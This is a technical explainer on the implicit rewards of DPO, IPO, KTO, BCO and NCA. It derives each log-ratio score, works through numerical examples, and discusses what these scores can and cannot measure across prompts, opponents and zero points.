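# The implicit rewards of IPO, KTO, ORPO, SimPO and other direct alignment objectives

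## What an implicit reward is

A large language model learns most of what it can do by predicting text. Developers then usually adjust it using comparisons, in which people or another model mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. The established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first fits a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a number, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high numbers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on the comparisons can replace both stages. Their method, DPO, is the best-known direct alignment objective, which is a loss that trains a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO came after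 it.

DPO's loss contains a score for each response, called the implicit reward. The score can be computed from the probabilities that the language model gives to the text, without a separate reward model. How far it can be considered a reward depends on how its formula is derived.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for winning, l for losing). Raters disagree with each other, so a theory of their choices has to supply a probability. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that

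P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, raters split evenly between them. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response 73% of the votes, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. To fit a reward model, a developer chooses the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. This means minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the dataset, a loss that depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

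Giving each response a single number is a strong assumption, because it implies that people who choose A over B and B over C should mostly choose A over C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that real preferences are sometimes circular, because different qualities decide different comparisons. They add that pairwise labels from annotators with different tastes cannot identify those tastes. DPO inherits the assumption and both of these problems.

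### From a reward to a model, and back

Suppose the reward r is known. Maximising it outright would push the language model towards whatever text scores highest, including text that the reward model scores wrongly. RLHF therefore charges a price for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the starting model:

maximise over π: E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with responses y drawn from π.

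The KL divergence is the average, over responses from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and the constant β > 0 sets how strongly it is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on two grounds. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without a penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

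The problem has an exact solution. Fix one prompt and divide the objective by −β. The task is now to minimise the average, over responses from π, of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β.

Next, define a sum over every possible response, the partition function, and use it to build a new distribution:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities in π_r add up to one. Substituting π_r into the average turns it into KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so only the KL term matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_r. The best model is therefore π_r, which gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z(x).

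That much was known before DPO. What Rafailov and colleagues did was to run the equation backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over all possible texts. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same number in both. It cancels. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, and writing π_θ for the model in training where π_r stood, yields the DPO loss for one pair:

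−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

Each of the two terms inside σ is a log-ratio reward, β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and their difference is the reward margin.

A language model doesn't need to be trained with DPO to have an implicit reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) notes that every language model defines one. Given any model and any reference, the log-ratio is a reward for which that model is optimal. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) calls this the model's induced reward. Before training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so every response has an implicit reward of zero.

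Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Let β be 1, and let the rewards be 0 for A and log 3, about 1.10, for B, so that three in four raters choose B. The optimal model weights A by 0.8 × 1 and B by 0.2 × 3, so Z is 1.4 and the new probabilities are 0.57 and 0.43. The log-ratio rewards are then −0.34 for A and 0.76 for B. Their difference is still 1.10, but each is lower than the original reward by log 1.4, or 0.34.

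### One free constant per prompt

The missing 0.34 is β log Z(x), which no amount of preference data can recover. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same choices between responses and lead to the same optimal model. They also prove that, if the reference gives every response a positive probability, each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member in log-ratio form, the one for which Z(x) = 1. So the log-ratio assigns a definite number to each response, but the condition Z(x) = 1, not the preference data, sets the overall level for each prompt.

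If every possible answer to a prompt is equally good, the optimal model is just the reference model and every log-ratio is zero, whether the answers are all excellent or all useless. A score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another is therefore no reason to think the first answer is better. The scores show only which answer gained more probability relative to the reference, and how much an answer can gain depends on the other possible answers to the same prompt.

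This matters for anyone who filters a dataset by score. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studied that use with explicit reward models, which have their own output layer for the score. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt does not change how that prompt's responses compare, so it does not affect best-of-n (drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score). But it can change which responses are selected when someone pools the responses to many prompts and keeps the top 30%. For each of six reward models, the paper subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. The rankings within each prompt stayed the same, but on the HelpSteer dataset the average helpfulness rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

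So the prompt-level part of an explicit reward can hold useful information, even though Bradley–Terry training leaves it unconstrained. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did not test implicit rewards. β log Z(x) is a kind of average of the reward over the reference model's responses, tilted towards the best of them, and the log-ratio already has that average subtracted. One would therefore not expect the log-ratio to do better across prompts, though this is a guess from the algebra.

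### Reward accuracy and likelihood ranking accuracy

The obvious test of an implicit reward within a prompt is reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher implicit reward. Reward accuracy is informative mainly on held-out pairs, which were not used in training. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a correct pair, so a model that has not changed from its reference scores exactly 50%. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduces RewardBench, a benchmark that uses the same kind of accuracy measure and scores DPO models by comparing log-ratios.

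Likelihood ranking accuracy leaves the reference model out. It is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. One might expect the two measures to agree, at least for a well-trained model. They need not, as the example with two answers already shows, with B as the preferred response:

| | A (rejected) | B (preferred) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's probability | 0.80 | 0.20 | A |
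| Optimal model's probability | 0.57 | 0.43 | A |
| Log-ratio reward, β = 1 | −0.34 | 0.76 | B |

This pair is correct under reward accuracy but wrong under likelihood ranking accuracy. The model in the table is the exact optimum, so the wrong ranking does not mean that training failed.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. For the optimal model, the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one equals the same difference under the reference model plus the reward difference divided by β. In the example that is −1.39 + 1.10, which is still negative. Lowering β to 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, raises the second term to 11 and makes B far more likely than the rejected response. But whole responses are long, and their log-probabilities are sums over tokens, the word-pieces in which a model writes.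 If each token lowers the log-probability by about one unit, a preferred response that is a dozen tokens longer than the rejected one is enough to cancel the 11.

Yang and colleagues show that a model can satisfy the log-ratio comparison on a pair and still be more likely to write the rejected response. They conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the optimal model gives preferred responses the higher probability, but this claims too much. The derivation of the equivalence doesn't depend on which response is more probable, and they acknowledge that the RLHF optimum would also favor the rejected response in such a case.

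Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured likelihood ranking accuracy for a range of preference-tuned models and found most of them below 60% on common datasets. One DPO model, Zephyr-7B-DPO, reached 42% on the AlpacaFarm validation set. Perfect optimisation would have given a median accuracy of 99% over a range of β values. Most of the shortfall here therefore arises because real training stops far from the optimum.

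Chen and colleagues also tracked a model with 2.8 billion parameters through DPO training. The loss fell and the reward margins grew, but at the lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. In their explanation, a wrong ranking flips only once the loss on that pair drops below a threshold determined by the reference model. In the example with A and B, the loss starts at 0.69 and reaches 0.29 at the optimum, but it would have to drop below 0.22 for the ranking to flip. These models are small by 2026 standards, but the threshold is a theorem and holds at any size.

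Chen and colleagues regard the likelihood ranking as the more important of the two in practice, since users receive samples from the model and not from the ratio. This is a good reason to use the likelihood ranking for predicting what a chatbot will write, but a weaker reason to use it for grading text the chatbot didn't write, because longer responses tend to have lower probabilities whatever their quality.

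### The formula and the loss

DPO combines a scoring formula and a training loss in one expression, but the two can be chosen separately. IPO keeps DPO's log-ratio and changes the loss to a squared one, while KTO keeps the log-ratio but trains on single responses labelled good or bad. SimPO scores a response by its average log-likelihood, and ORPO by its odds, both without a reference model. A researcher can train a model with one of these losses and score responses with the formula from another, so a claim that one method has a "better reward" than another is ambiguous unless it specifies both the scoring formula and the training loss.

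*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared methods using the same preliminary fine-tuning stage and a tuned β for each, and separated the score (log-ratio or odds) from the type of loss. A pairwise loss depends on the difference between two scores, while a pointwise loss pushes each score up or down on its own. The type of loss affected the quality of the trained models more than the choice of score did. But the main experiments measured quality by judges' ratings of the models' own answers, and did not test how well each score ranks answers from other sources.

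Razin and colleagues tested the effect of the formula by training pairs of reward models from the same language model, on the same data and with the same Bradley–Terry loss. In each pair, one model scored responses by the log-ratio and the other through a linear layer on the network's internal representation of the text. The log-ratio models were usually less accurate at ranking new responses from the same source and responses that had been paraphrased or translated. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, they did as well as the other models or better. The formula can therefore matter a good deal for how well a model grades responses, even if it has little effect on what a model writes.

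### Two senses in which a reward can mean something

An implicit reward can be meaningful because it solves a stated problem about preferences. DPO seeks the reward that best explains the recorded choices under Bradley–Terry, in a form that makes the model itself optimal for the KL-penalised objective. Any language model, even one with randomly scrambled weights, is optimal for its own log-ratio, so the reward's meaning comes entirely from its link to the preferences. That link holds only if Bradley–Terry describes the raters and the model is flexible enough to represent the solution.

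The proof in the DPO paper allows π to be any distribution, which makes the need for a flexible model easy to overlook. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with one prompt, three responses and a model with a single adjustable parameter. Close to the starting point, the implicit rewards of the first two responses can change only by equal and opposite amounts, while the third stays at zero. The reward DPO fits then depends on how often each pair occurs in the data, and it can reverse the true order of two responses. Real models have billions of parameters, so the example doesn't establish that any of them has this problem, but it does show that the guarantee for unrestricted distributions does not automatically carry over to a trained network.

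A reward can also be meaningful because it ranks unseen responses well. This is tested empirically, so a formula can pass without a derivation, even if the model used to compute it is bad at the task. Razin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs in which the preferred response was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to its start, and the rejected response was some other ordering of the points. On test pairs, the log-ratio picked the true cycle 99.3% of the time, but the same model never produced a correct cycle itself. This is possible because, by their theorem, the log-ratio can separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin δ even if the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts and this factor is a thousand,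 the trained model succeeds at most once in a billion.

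## Rewards measured against a reference model: IPO and KTO

IPO and KTO keep DPO's log-ratio but change the loss, which determines what the log-ratio estimates. In DPO it estimates a response's Bradley–Terry strength, and in IPO it estimates how often the response would win against a pool of other responses. KTO's log-ratio is harder to interpret as an estimate because the loss has no balance point where a score would settle, but it has a zero point, which the other two log-ratios lack.

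### IPO: win rates in place of strengths

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object that RLHF and DPO both convert comparisons into strengths before doing anything else with them. Their alternative works with the comparison probabilities directly. Fix a prompt, and let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers y to y′. Let μ be the data-collecting policy, meaning the model or mixture of models that wrote the responses the raters saw. The general objective is

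maximise over π: E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from μ.

Here τ corresponds to β, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. The choice of Ψ determines how much a given increase in the probability of winning adds to the objective. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1−q)), and Bradley–Terry holds, then Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO.

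Log-odds climb steeply near certainty. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. IPO, short for identity preference optimisation, leaves the probability as it is, with Ψ(q) = q, so the same two improvements count for 0.1 and 0.009. The quantity to maximise is then the win rate:

w(y) = the average of p(y ≻ y′) over responses y′ from μ.

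Apart from this swap, the problem is the KL-penalised one from which DPO starts, and the solution has the same form, with w in place of r. Write h(y,y′) for the log-ratio gap between two responses, before any multiplication by a constant:

h(y,y′) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)).

For the optimal model, h(y,y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/τ. Multiplying this gap by τ gives IPO's reward margin, which is therefore the difference between the two responses' win rates. The derivation doesn't assume that raters' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model or that they are transitive.

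### One target for every pair

Nobody knows w(y) for a real response. A dataset holds only individual verdicts, usually one per pair. Azar and colleagues prove that training on the verdicts gives the same answer, with this loss for each pair:

(h(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2τ))².

The target 1/(2τ) comes from counting each comparison in both orders. The raw target for h is 1/τ when the winner is named first and 0 when the loser is. Reversing the order only flips the sign of h, so the average of the two squared errors is ½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²], which equals (h − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fits IPO and DPO into one framework in which each loss pulls the reward margin towards a target, which is 1/2 for IPO and infinity for DPO.

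IPO's loss has the same target for every pair, but it can still recover win rates because the model has only one log-ratio per response, which has to be a compromise between all the pairs that response appears in. Azar and colleagues tested IPO on a dataset of three comparisons in which a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. At τ = 0.1 the target gap for every pair is 5, but if the gaps a–b and b–c were both 5, the gap a–c would be 10. The least-squares compromise is 3.33 for a–b, 3.33 for b–c and 6.67 for a–c. If all three responses are equally common as opponents, and a response that meets itself gets half a win, the win rates are 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. The differences between these win rates, divided by τ, equal the fitted gaps.

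The proof assumes that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from μ, and that μ can produce exactly the same responses as the reference model. If the reference model can produce a response that μ never does, the loss doesn't constrain that response's probability, so infinitely many models are optimal. Interpreting the score as a win rate is therefore safest for responses that resemble the training data.

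Many real datasets contain only one pair per prompt, which leaves nothing to average within a prompt. The target is 5 whether every rater would have agreed with the verdict or barely half of them. The network can recover win rates only if it treats similar prompts and responses alike, so that conflicting verdicts on similar pairs are averaged together. How well this works depends on how the network generalizes, which the derivation does not address.

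*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant, RIPO, for datasets that also record how much better the preferred response was. The target for the reward margin becomes 1/2 plus a multiple of the difference between the two ratings. The spacing of the rewards can then come from the ratings, but the rewards can no longer be interpreted purely as win rates.

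### When one response always wins

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, equally common in the data, and every rater prefers A. Half of A's comparisons are against B, which count as wins, and half are against A itself, which count as half a win each. A's win rate is therefore 3/4, and B's is 1/4. The win rates differ by 0.5, so at τ = 0.1 the log-ratio gap is 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the reference model gave A and B equal probabilities, the IPO model generates A 99.3% of the time. At τ = 1 the gap falls to 0.5 and the share to 62%, so a larger τ keeps the model closer to the reference.

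DPO behaves differently here. Bradley–Terry can produce a 100% preference only if the difference in strength is infinite, so the best log-ratio gap has no bound, whatever the value of β. The optimal DPO model never writes B. The following table gives the optimal log-ratio gaps when raters are less unanimous:

| Share of raters who prefer A to B | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
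| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no bound | 5.0 |

When β and τ are set to the same number, IPO's gap is about a quarter of DPO's for preference probabilities near 50%. A comparison of the two methods at equal values is therefore between models that have moved different distances from the reference.

The last row matters in practice because small samples are often unanimous even when the population is not. If 80% of raters prefer A and three of them vote, there is a 51% chance that all three choose A. DPO then pushes the gap toward infinity, although the correct gap is 13.9. In the experiment with a, b and c, Azar and colleagues found that DPO put all its probability on a at every value of τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when τ was large.

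Azar and colleagues worked only with three or four abstract responses and left larger tests to future work, so their experiments don't show how serious this problem is for language models. They also note that early stopping restrains DPO. Real DPO runs stop far from the optimum, as the measurements of ranking accuracy in the previous section indicate, so few models come close to an infinite gap. A finite target is also possible without a squared loss. Sun and colleagues include in their framework cDPO, a smoothed version of DPO that treats each label as correct with probability c. Its target for the reward margin is log(c/(1−c)), or 2.2 when c is 0.9, which keeps margins bounded while preserving the Bradley–Terry scale.

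### The opponents are part of the reward

When Bradley–Terry does describe the raters, IPO and DPO agree about which response is better and disagree about how much better. Take three responses, A, B and C, with strengths 0, 1 and 5. Against B, A wins with probability σ(−1), or 0.27. Against C it wins with probability σ(−5), or 0.007, and against itself it gets 0.5. If the three are equally common as opponents, A's win rate is the average of these, 0.26. The same sum gives the other values, and the last two rows repeat it with different opponents:

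| | A | B | C | Gap A–B | Gap B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry strength | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Win rate, opponents equally common | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Win rate, 80% of opponents are A | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Win rate, 80% of opponents are C | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

On the Bradley–Terry scale, the step from B to C is four times the step from A to B. In win rates, it is 2.6 times as large against an even mix of opponents, 1.5 times against mostly weak ones and 8 times against mostly strong ones. Only the mix of opponents differs between these rows. An IPO reward margin of 0.3 therefore depends on the pool of opponents as well as the two responses, and adding a weak model's outputs to the dataset changes the rewards of responses already in it.

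Under Bradley–Terry, the distribution of opponents, μ, can't change the order of the three responses, because a stronger response has a better chance against every opponent. It can change the order when preferences are circular. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If 80% of opponents are B and the rest are split evenly between A and C, the win rates are 0.85 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.15 for C. If 80% are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, then B comes first with 0.85 and A comes last. These preferences don't determine a best response, so any objective that picks one must rely on something else, and IPO relies on μ.

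Azar and colleagues report a case in which IPO and DPO favour different responses, and they present it as an illustration of DPO's weakness. Of the four responses, the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth 75% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO favoured the first. Azar and colleagues attribute this difference to the first response's 99% win rate over the second.

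The disagreement presumably came from the sampling of pairs or from the optimisation, because the preferences alone do not explain it. Setting the derivative of the DPO loss to zero shows that, at the optimum, each response's predicted win rate against μ equals its observed win rate. A response with a higher fitted strength always has a higher predicted win rate, so DPO must order the responses by win rate, as IPO does. When all pairs are equally common, the win rate is 0.69 for the fourth response and 0.50 for the first. For models flexible enough to reach their optimum, trained on pairs drawn independently from the same μ, the two losses put the rewards in the same order but space them differently.

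### KTO: a value for each response

Comparisons are expensive to collect, and products more often record a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for such labels. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point z₀. The value of an outcome z is (z − z₀)^α for a gain and −λ(z₀ − z)^α for a loss. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with monetary gambles gave median values of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ, so a loss counted for more than twice as much as an equal gain.

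KTO keeps the reference point and replaces the powers with the logistic function σ, which is easier to optimise. Its outcome is the plain log-ratio, r(x,y) = log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The value of a response is

λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) if its label is desirable, and λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) if its label is undesirable.

The loss is the average of λ_y − v, where v is this value and λ_y is the weight for that response. It falls when the rewards of desirable responses rise above z₀ and those of undesirable responses fall below it. The constant β appears in the value function instead of the reward, which does not change how the reward ranks two responses.

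The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default. When one label is much rarer than the other, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise choosing them so that λ_D times the number of desirable examples is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U times the number of undesirable examples. For example, if there are ten undesirable examples for each desirable one and λ_U is 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. For tasks where avoiding bad answers matters more than producing good ones, such as preventing toxic output, they advise making the product for undesirable examples the larger of the two.

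Ethayarajh and colleagues also define implied rewards more generally, in a form that covers DPO, as l(y) log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where l(y) is any positive normalising factor. A loss then subtracts the reward's average over some reference distribution Q and passes the result through a non-decreasing function. For DPO, l is β and Q puts all its weight on the rejected response. For KTO, l is 1 and Q is the model in training. Later papers sometimes quote the general formula as if it were KTO's own, as *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does. The difference matters for rankings because a factor l(y) that varied with the response, for example with its length, could reverse the order of two responses. Standard KTO has no such factor.

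### The zero point

A preference label constrains only the difference between two responses' scores. KTO learns from labels on single responses, such as a thumbs-up, so it needs a value that separates good scores from bad ones. It uses z₀, the KL divergence between the model and its reference.

Since this divergence is an average log-ratio over the model's own responses, r − z₀ is positive when a response has gained more probability than the model's responses have on average. In the previous section's two-answer example, z₀ is about 0.13, so the log-ratios of −0.34 and 0.76 become adjusted scores of −0.47 and 0.63.

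Computing the average exactly would mean sampling from the model throughout training, which is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. Within a small batch of examples, they pair each prompt with the response to the next prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and use zero if the result is negative. They avoid the matching responses because annotators or dataset builders often chose them for being very good or very bad, which gives them extreme log-ratios. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased, since a model is unlikely to answer one prompt with the response to another. If the model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the desirable examples, the estimate soon approaches zero, and they suggest setting it to zero.

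All the examples in a batch share one estimate of z₀, so adding a constant to the scores for a single prompt changes KTO's loss. Suppose β is 1, z₀ is 0, and a good response has a score of 1 while a bad response to the same prompt has a score of −1. Each contributes 1 − σ(1) = 0.27 to KTO's loss, for a total of 0.54. Adding 2 to both scores raises them to 3 and 1. The good response then contributes 0.05 and the bad one 0.73, for a total of 0.78. DPO's loss on the pair is 0.13 in both cases because the scores still differ by 2.

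Ethayarajh and colleagues state as a theorem that rewards differing only by a constant per prompt, which are therefore equivalent for DPO, can assign different values to the responses. The theorem requires z₀ to stay fixed when the constant is added. This condition is needed because z₀ is by definition an average of rewards, and if it shifted with them, the constant would cancel in KTO too.

Unlike DPO, KTO penalises a model for making a desirable response less probable, whatever happens to the undesirable one. This helps in practice because models trained with DPO often show likelihood displacement, in which preferred responses become less probable during training even though the reward margin grows. The protection is only partial, as Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the implied rewards of desirable and undesirable examples both decline if the learning rate is too high.

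A positive KTO score doesn't mean that a response is good in absolute terms, for two reasons. First, the score is a log-ratio, so it depends on the other possible answers to the prompt, whether those are good or bad. Second, the zero point is absolute only if the labels are. In most of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues obtained labels by splitting preference pairs, counting the preferred response as desirable and the rejected one as undesirable, which they call a naive assumption made for simplicity. The better of two terrible answers then counts as desirable and the worse of two excellent ones as undesirable, so the threshold between desirable and undesirable can't mark a fixed level of quality.

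Reward magnitudes are also not comparable across methods. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend training KTO with a learning rate two to ten times DPO's, because KTO's adjusted rewards tend to be much smaller.

### Saturation, noise and missing balance points

The logistic curve is flat at both ends, so KTO learns little from examples whose reward r is far from z₀. An example's gradient is proportional to σ(βz)(1 − σ(βz)), where z = r − z₀. This factor is 0.25 at z = 0, 0.045 when βz is ±3, and 0.007 when βz is ±5. As under DPO, examples that the model already gets right contribute little, but under KTO so do examples that it gets badly wrong.

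Suppose an annotator mislabels a pair, and during training its log-ratio gap falls to −50, strongly against the label. With β = 0.1, DPO's gradient weight on that pair is about twice its initial value, which is close to its maximum. IPO's weight grows with the distance from its target of 5, so it is eleven times its initial value. For an example labelled desirable whose log-ratio is 50 below z₀, KTO's weight is less than 3% of its initial value.

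Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this as useful protection against noisy labels, but they acknowledge that the loss cannot distinguish a mislabelled example from a correct one that is hard to learn. KTO may therefore ignore examples that it needs to recover the true reward, so they recommend a lower β and more passes over the data. However, every log-ratio is zero when training begins, so a mislabelled example starts with full weight. KTO ignores it only after other examples have moved the model far enough against its label.

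To test the shape of the curve, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced 1 − σ with −log σ, which still gives a substantial gradient on badly wrong examples. Training on UltraFeedback with this change lowered the model's scores by 9.4 points on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and by 11.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These scores measure what the model writes, so they are not direct evidence of how well its rewards rank other responses.

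Suppose a share p of users label a response desirable. Its expected KTO loss is pλ_D(1 − σ(u)) + (1 − p)λ_U σ(u), where u = β(r − z₀). This is linear in σ(u), so the minimum is always at one end. If pλ_D is greater than (1 − p)λ_U, the loss pushes the score up without limit, and if it is smaller, down without limit. In both cases, the score never settles at a value from which p could be recovered. With equal weights, the score follows the majority. With λ_D at 10 and λ_U at 1, one desirable label in ten is enough to push it up.

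Ethayarajh and colleagues present a version of this as an advantage. When most raters prefer A but the reference model heavily favours B, DPO's optimum can leave B more probable, as in the previous section's example, whereas KTO with equal weights increases the probability of A relative to B at every step. DPO also moves towards A, but only until the log-ratio gap reaches log(p/(1−p))/β, so its reward reflects the size of the majority. Under KTO, a 60% majority and a 90% majority move the model in the same direction, and only the speed differs. This makes KTO more likely to write the majority's choice, but it also makes the magnitude of its reward harder to interpret.

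### Does the reference point do what KTO's designers intend?

Ethayarajh and colleagues explain that z₀ forces the model to learn what specifically makes an example desirable. If the model raises the reward of a desirable example in a blunt way, the KL divergence also rises and the loss does not improve.

Their own formula for the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model, raises an objection to this account. They treat z₀ as a constant when they compute the gradient, so it contains no term that penalises a rise in KL divergence. The gradient always points towards higher probability for a desirable example and lower probability for an undesirable one, and z₀ affects only the size of the step. In the blunt case, r and z₀ rise together, so r − z₀ and the step size stay the same. The loss does not improve, but the model keeps moving in the same direction.

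Ethayarajh and colleagues say they leave z₀ out of the gradient for stability, and they describe it there as existing "purely to control the loss saturation". This description seems more accurate, and with it they concede most of the objection. The algebra gives a better defence of their choice. If the gradient did pass through z₀, desirable examples would push the KL divergence down, but undesirable ones would push it up, because their value increases with z₀ − r. On balanced data the two effects would largely cancel, so letting the gradient through would not have produced the steady penalty that the intuitive account describes.

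Controlling saturation may still be worthwhile. In the same series of tests, fixing z₀ at zero lowered the BBH score by 3.6 points and the GSM8K score by 4.0. But z₀ doesn't affect how a finished model's rewards rank two responses to the same prompt.

### Two other losses on the same log-ratio

Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) also learns from single labels, but it stays closer to DPO. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat the log-ratio reward r = β log(π_θ/π_ref) as the output of an ordinary classifier that predicts thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For a good response with reward r_w and a bad one with reward r_l, they prove that

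−log σ(r_w − r_l) < −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l).

The left side is DPO's loss and the right side is the classifier's. The inequality holds because (1 + e^(−r_w))(1 + e^(r_l)) expands to 1 + e^(−(r_w − r_l)) plus two positive terms. A low classifier loss therefore guarantees a low DPO loss, even if no two responses in the data share a prompt.

The two leftover terms are large when both rewards lie on the same side of zero, so BCO subtracts a shift δ from every reward. The best δ for one pair is the midpoint of its rewards. In the earlier example, with scores of 3 and 1, DPO's loss was 0.13. The classifier's loss is 1.36 without a shift and 0.63 with δ = 2. In training, Jung and colleagues set δ to the midpoint between the average reward of thumbs-up examples and the average reward of thumbs-down examples. BCO's zero point therefore comes from the labelled data, while KTO's comes from the KL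 divergence.

BCO's remaining ingredient deals with feedback that differs by topic. If a chatbot writes well and codes badly, most thumbs-up examples will be about writing and most thumbs-down examples about code. The comparison with DPO holds only if both sets have the same mix of prompts. Jung and colleagues therefore weight each thumbs-down example by the estimated odds that its prompt would come from the thumbs-up set. The full loss is

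−E₊[log σ(r − δ)] − E₋[ω(x) log σ(−(r − δ))],

where E₊ and E₋ are averages over the thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples and ω(x) is that weight.

Because BCO uses −log σ, it has the balance point that KTO lacks. If a share p of users like a response and ω is 1, that response's terms in the loss are smallest when σ(r − δ) = p. BCO's gradient also stays large on badly wrong examples, which hurt KTO in the test with −log σ. Jung and colleagues found that the classifier loss without a shift did worse than DPO. Adding the shift improved it with both of their models on both datasets, and in two of the four cases it then beat DPO. They had GPT-4 judge the models' own answers and used the midpoint δ in place of a KL estimate, so the two papers' results do not contradict each other. The results do suggest that the zero point and the curve need testing together.

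Noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) arrives at single-response terms by another route. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, imagine that a coin toss decides whether a response comes from the reference model or from the optimal model, and that a classifier has to guess which. The probability that it came from the optimal model is σ(log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))), so a perfect classifier's output is exactly the log-ratio. The method accepts numerical ratings for any number of responses. For a single preference pair, with r again multiplied by β, the loss is

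−log σ(r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_w) − ½ log σ(−r_l).

The preferred response appears in two terms, one that raises its reward and one that lowers it. They balance where σ(r_w) = 2/3, which means r_w = log 2, or about 0.69. The loss only lowers the reward of the rejected response. It therefore moves the preferred response towards a modest positive reward and counteracts any fall below it. Chen, He and colleagues report that this prevented the decline in the probability of preferred responses that they saw under DPO.

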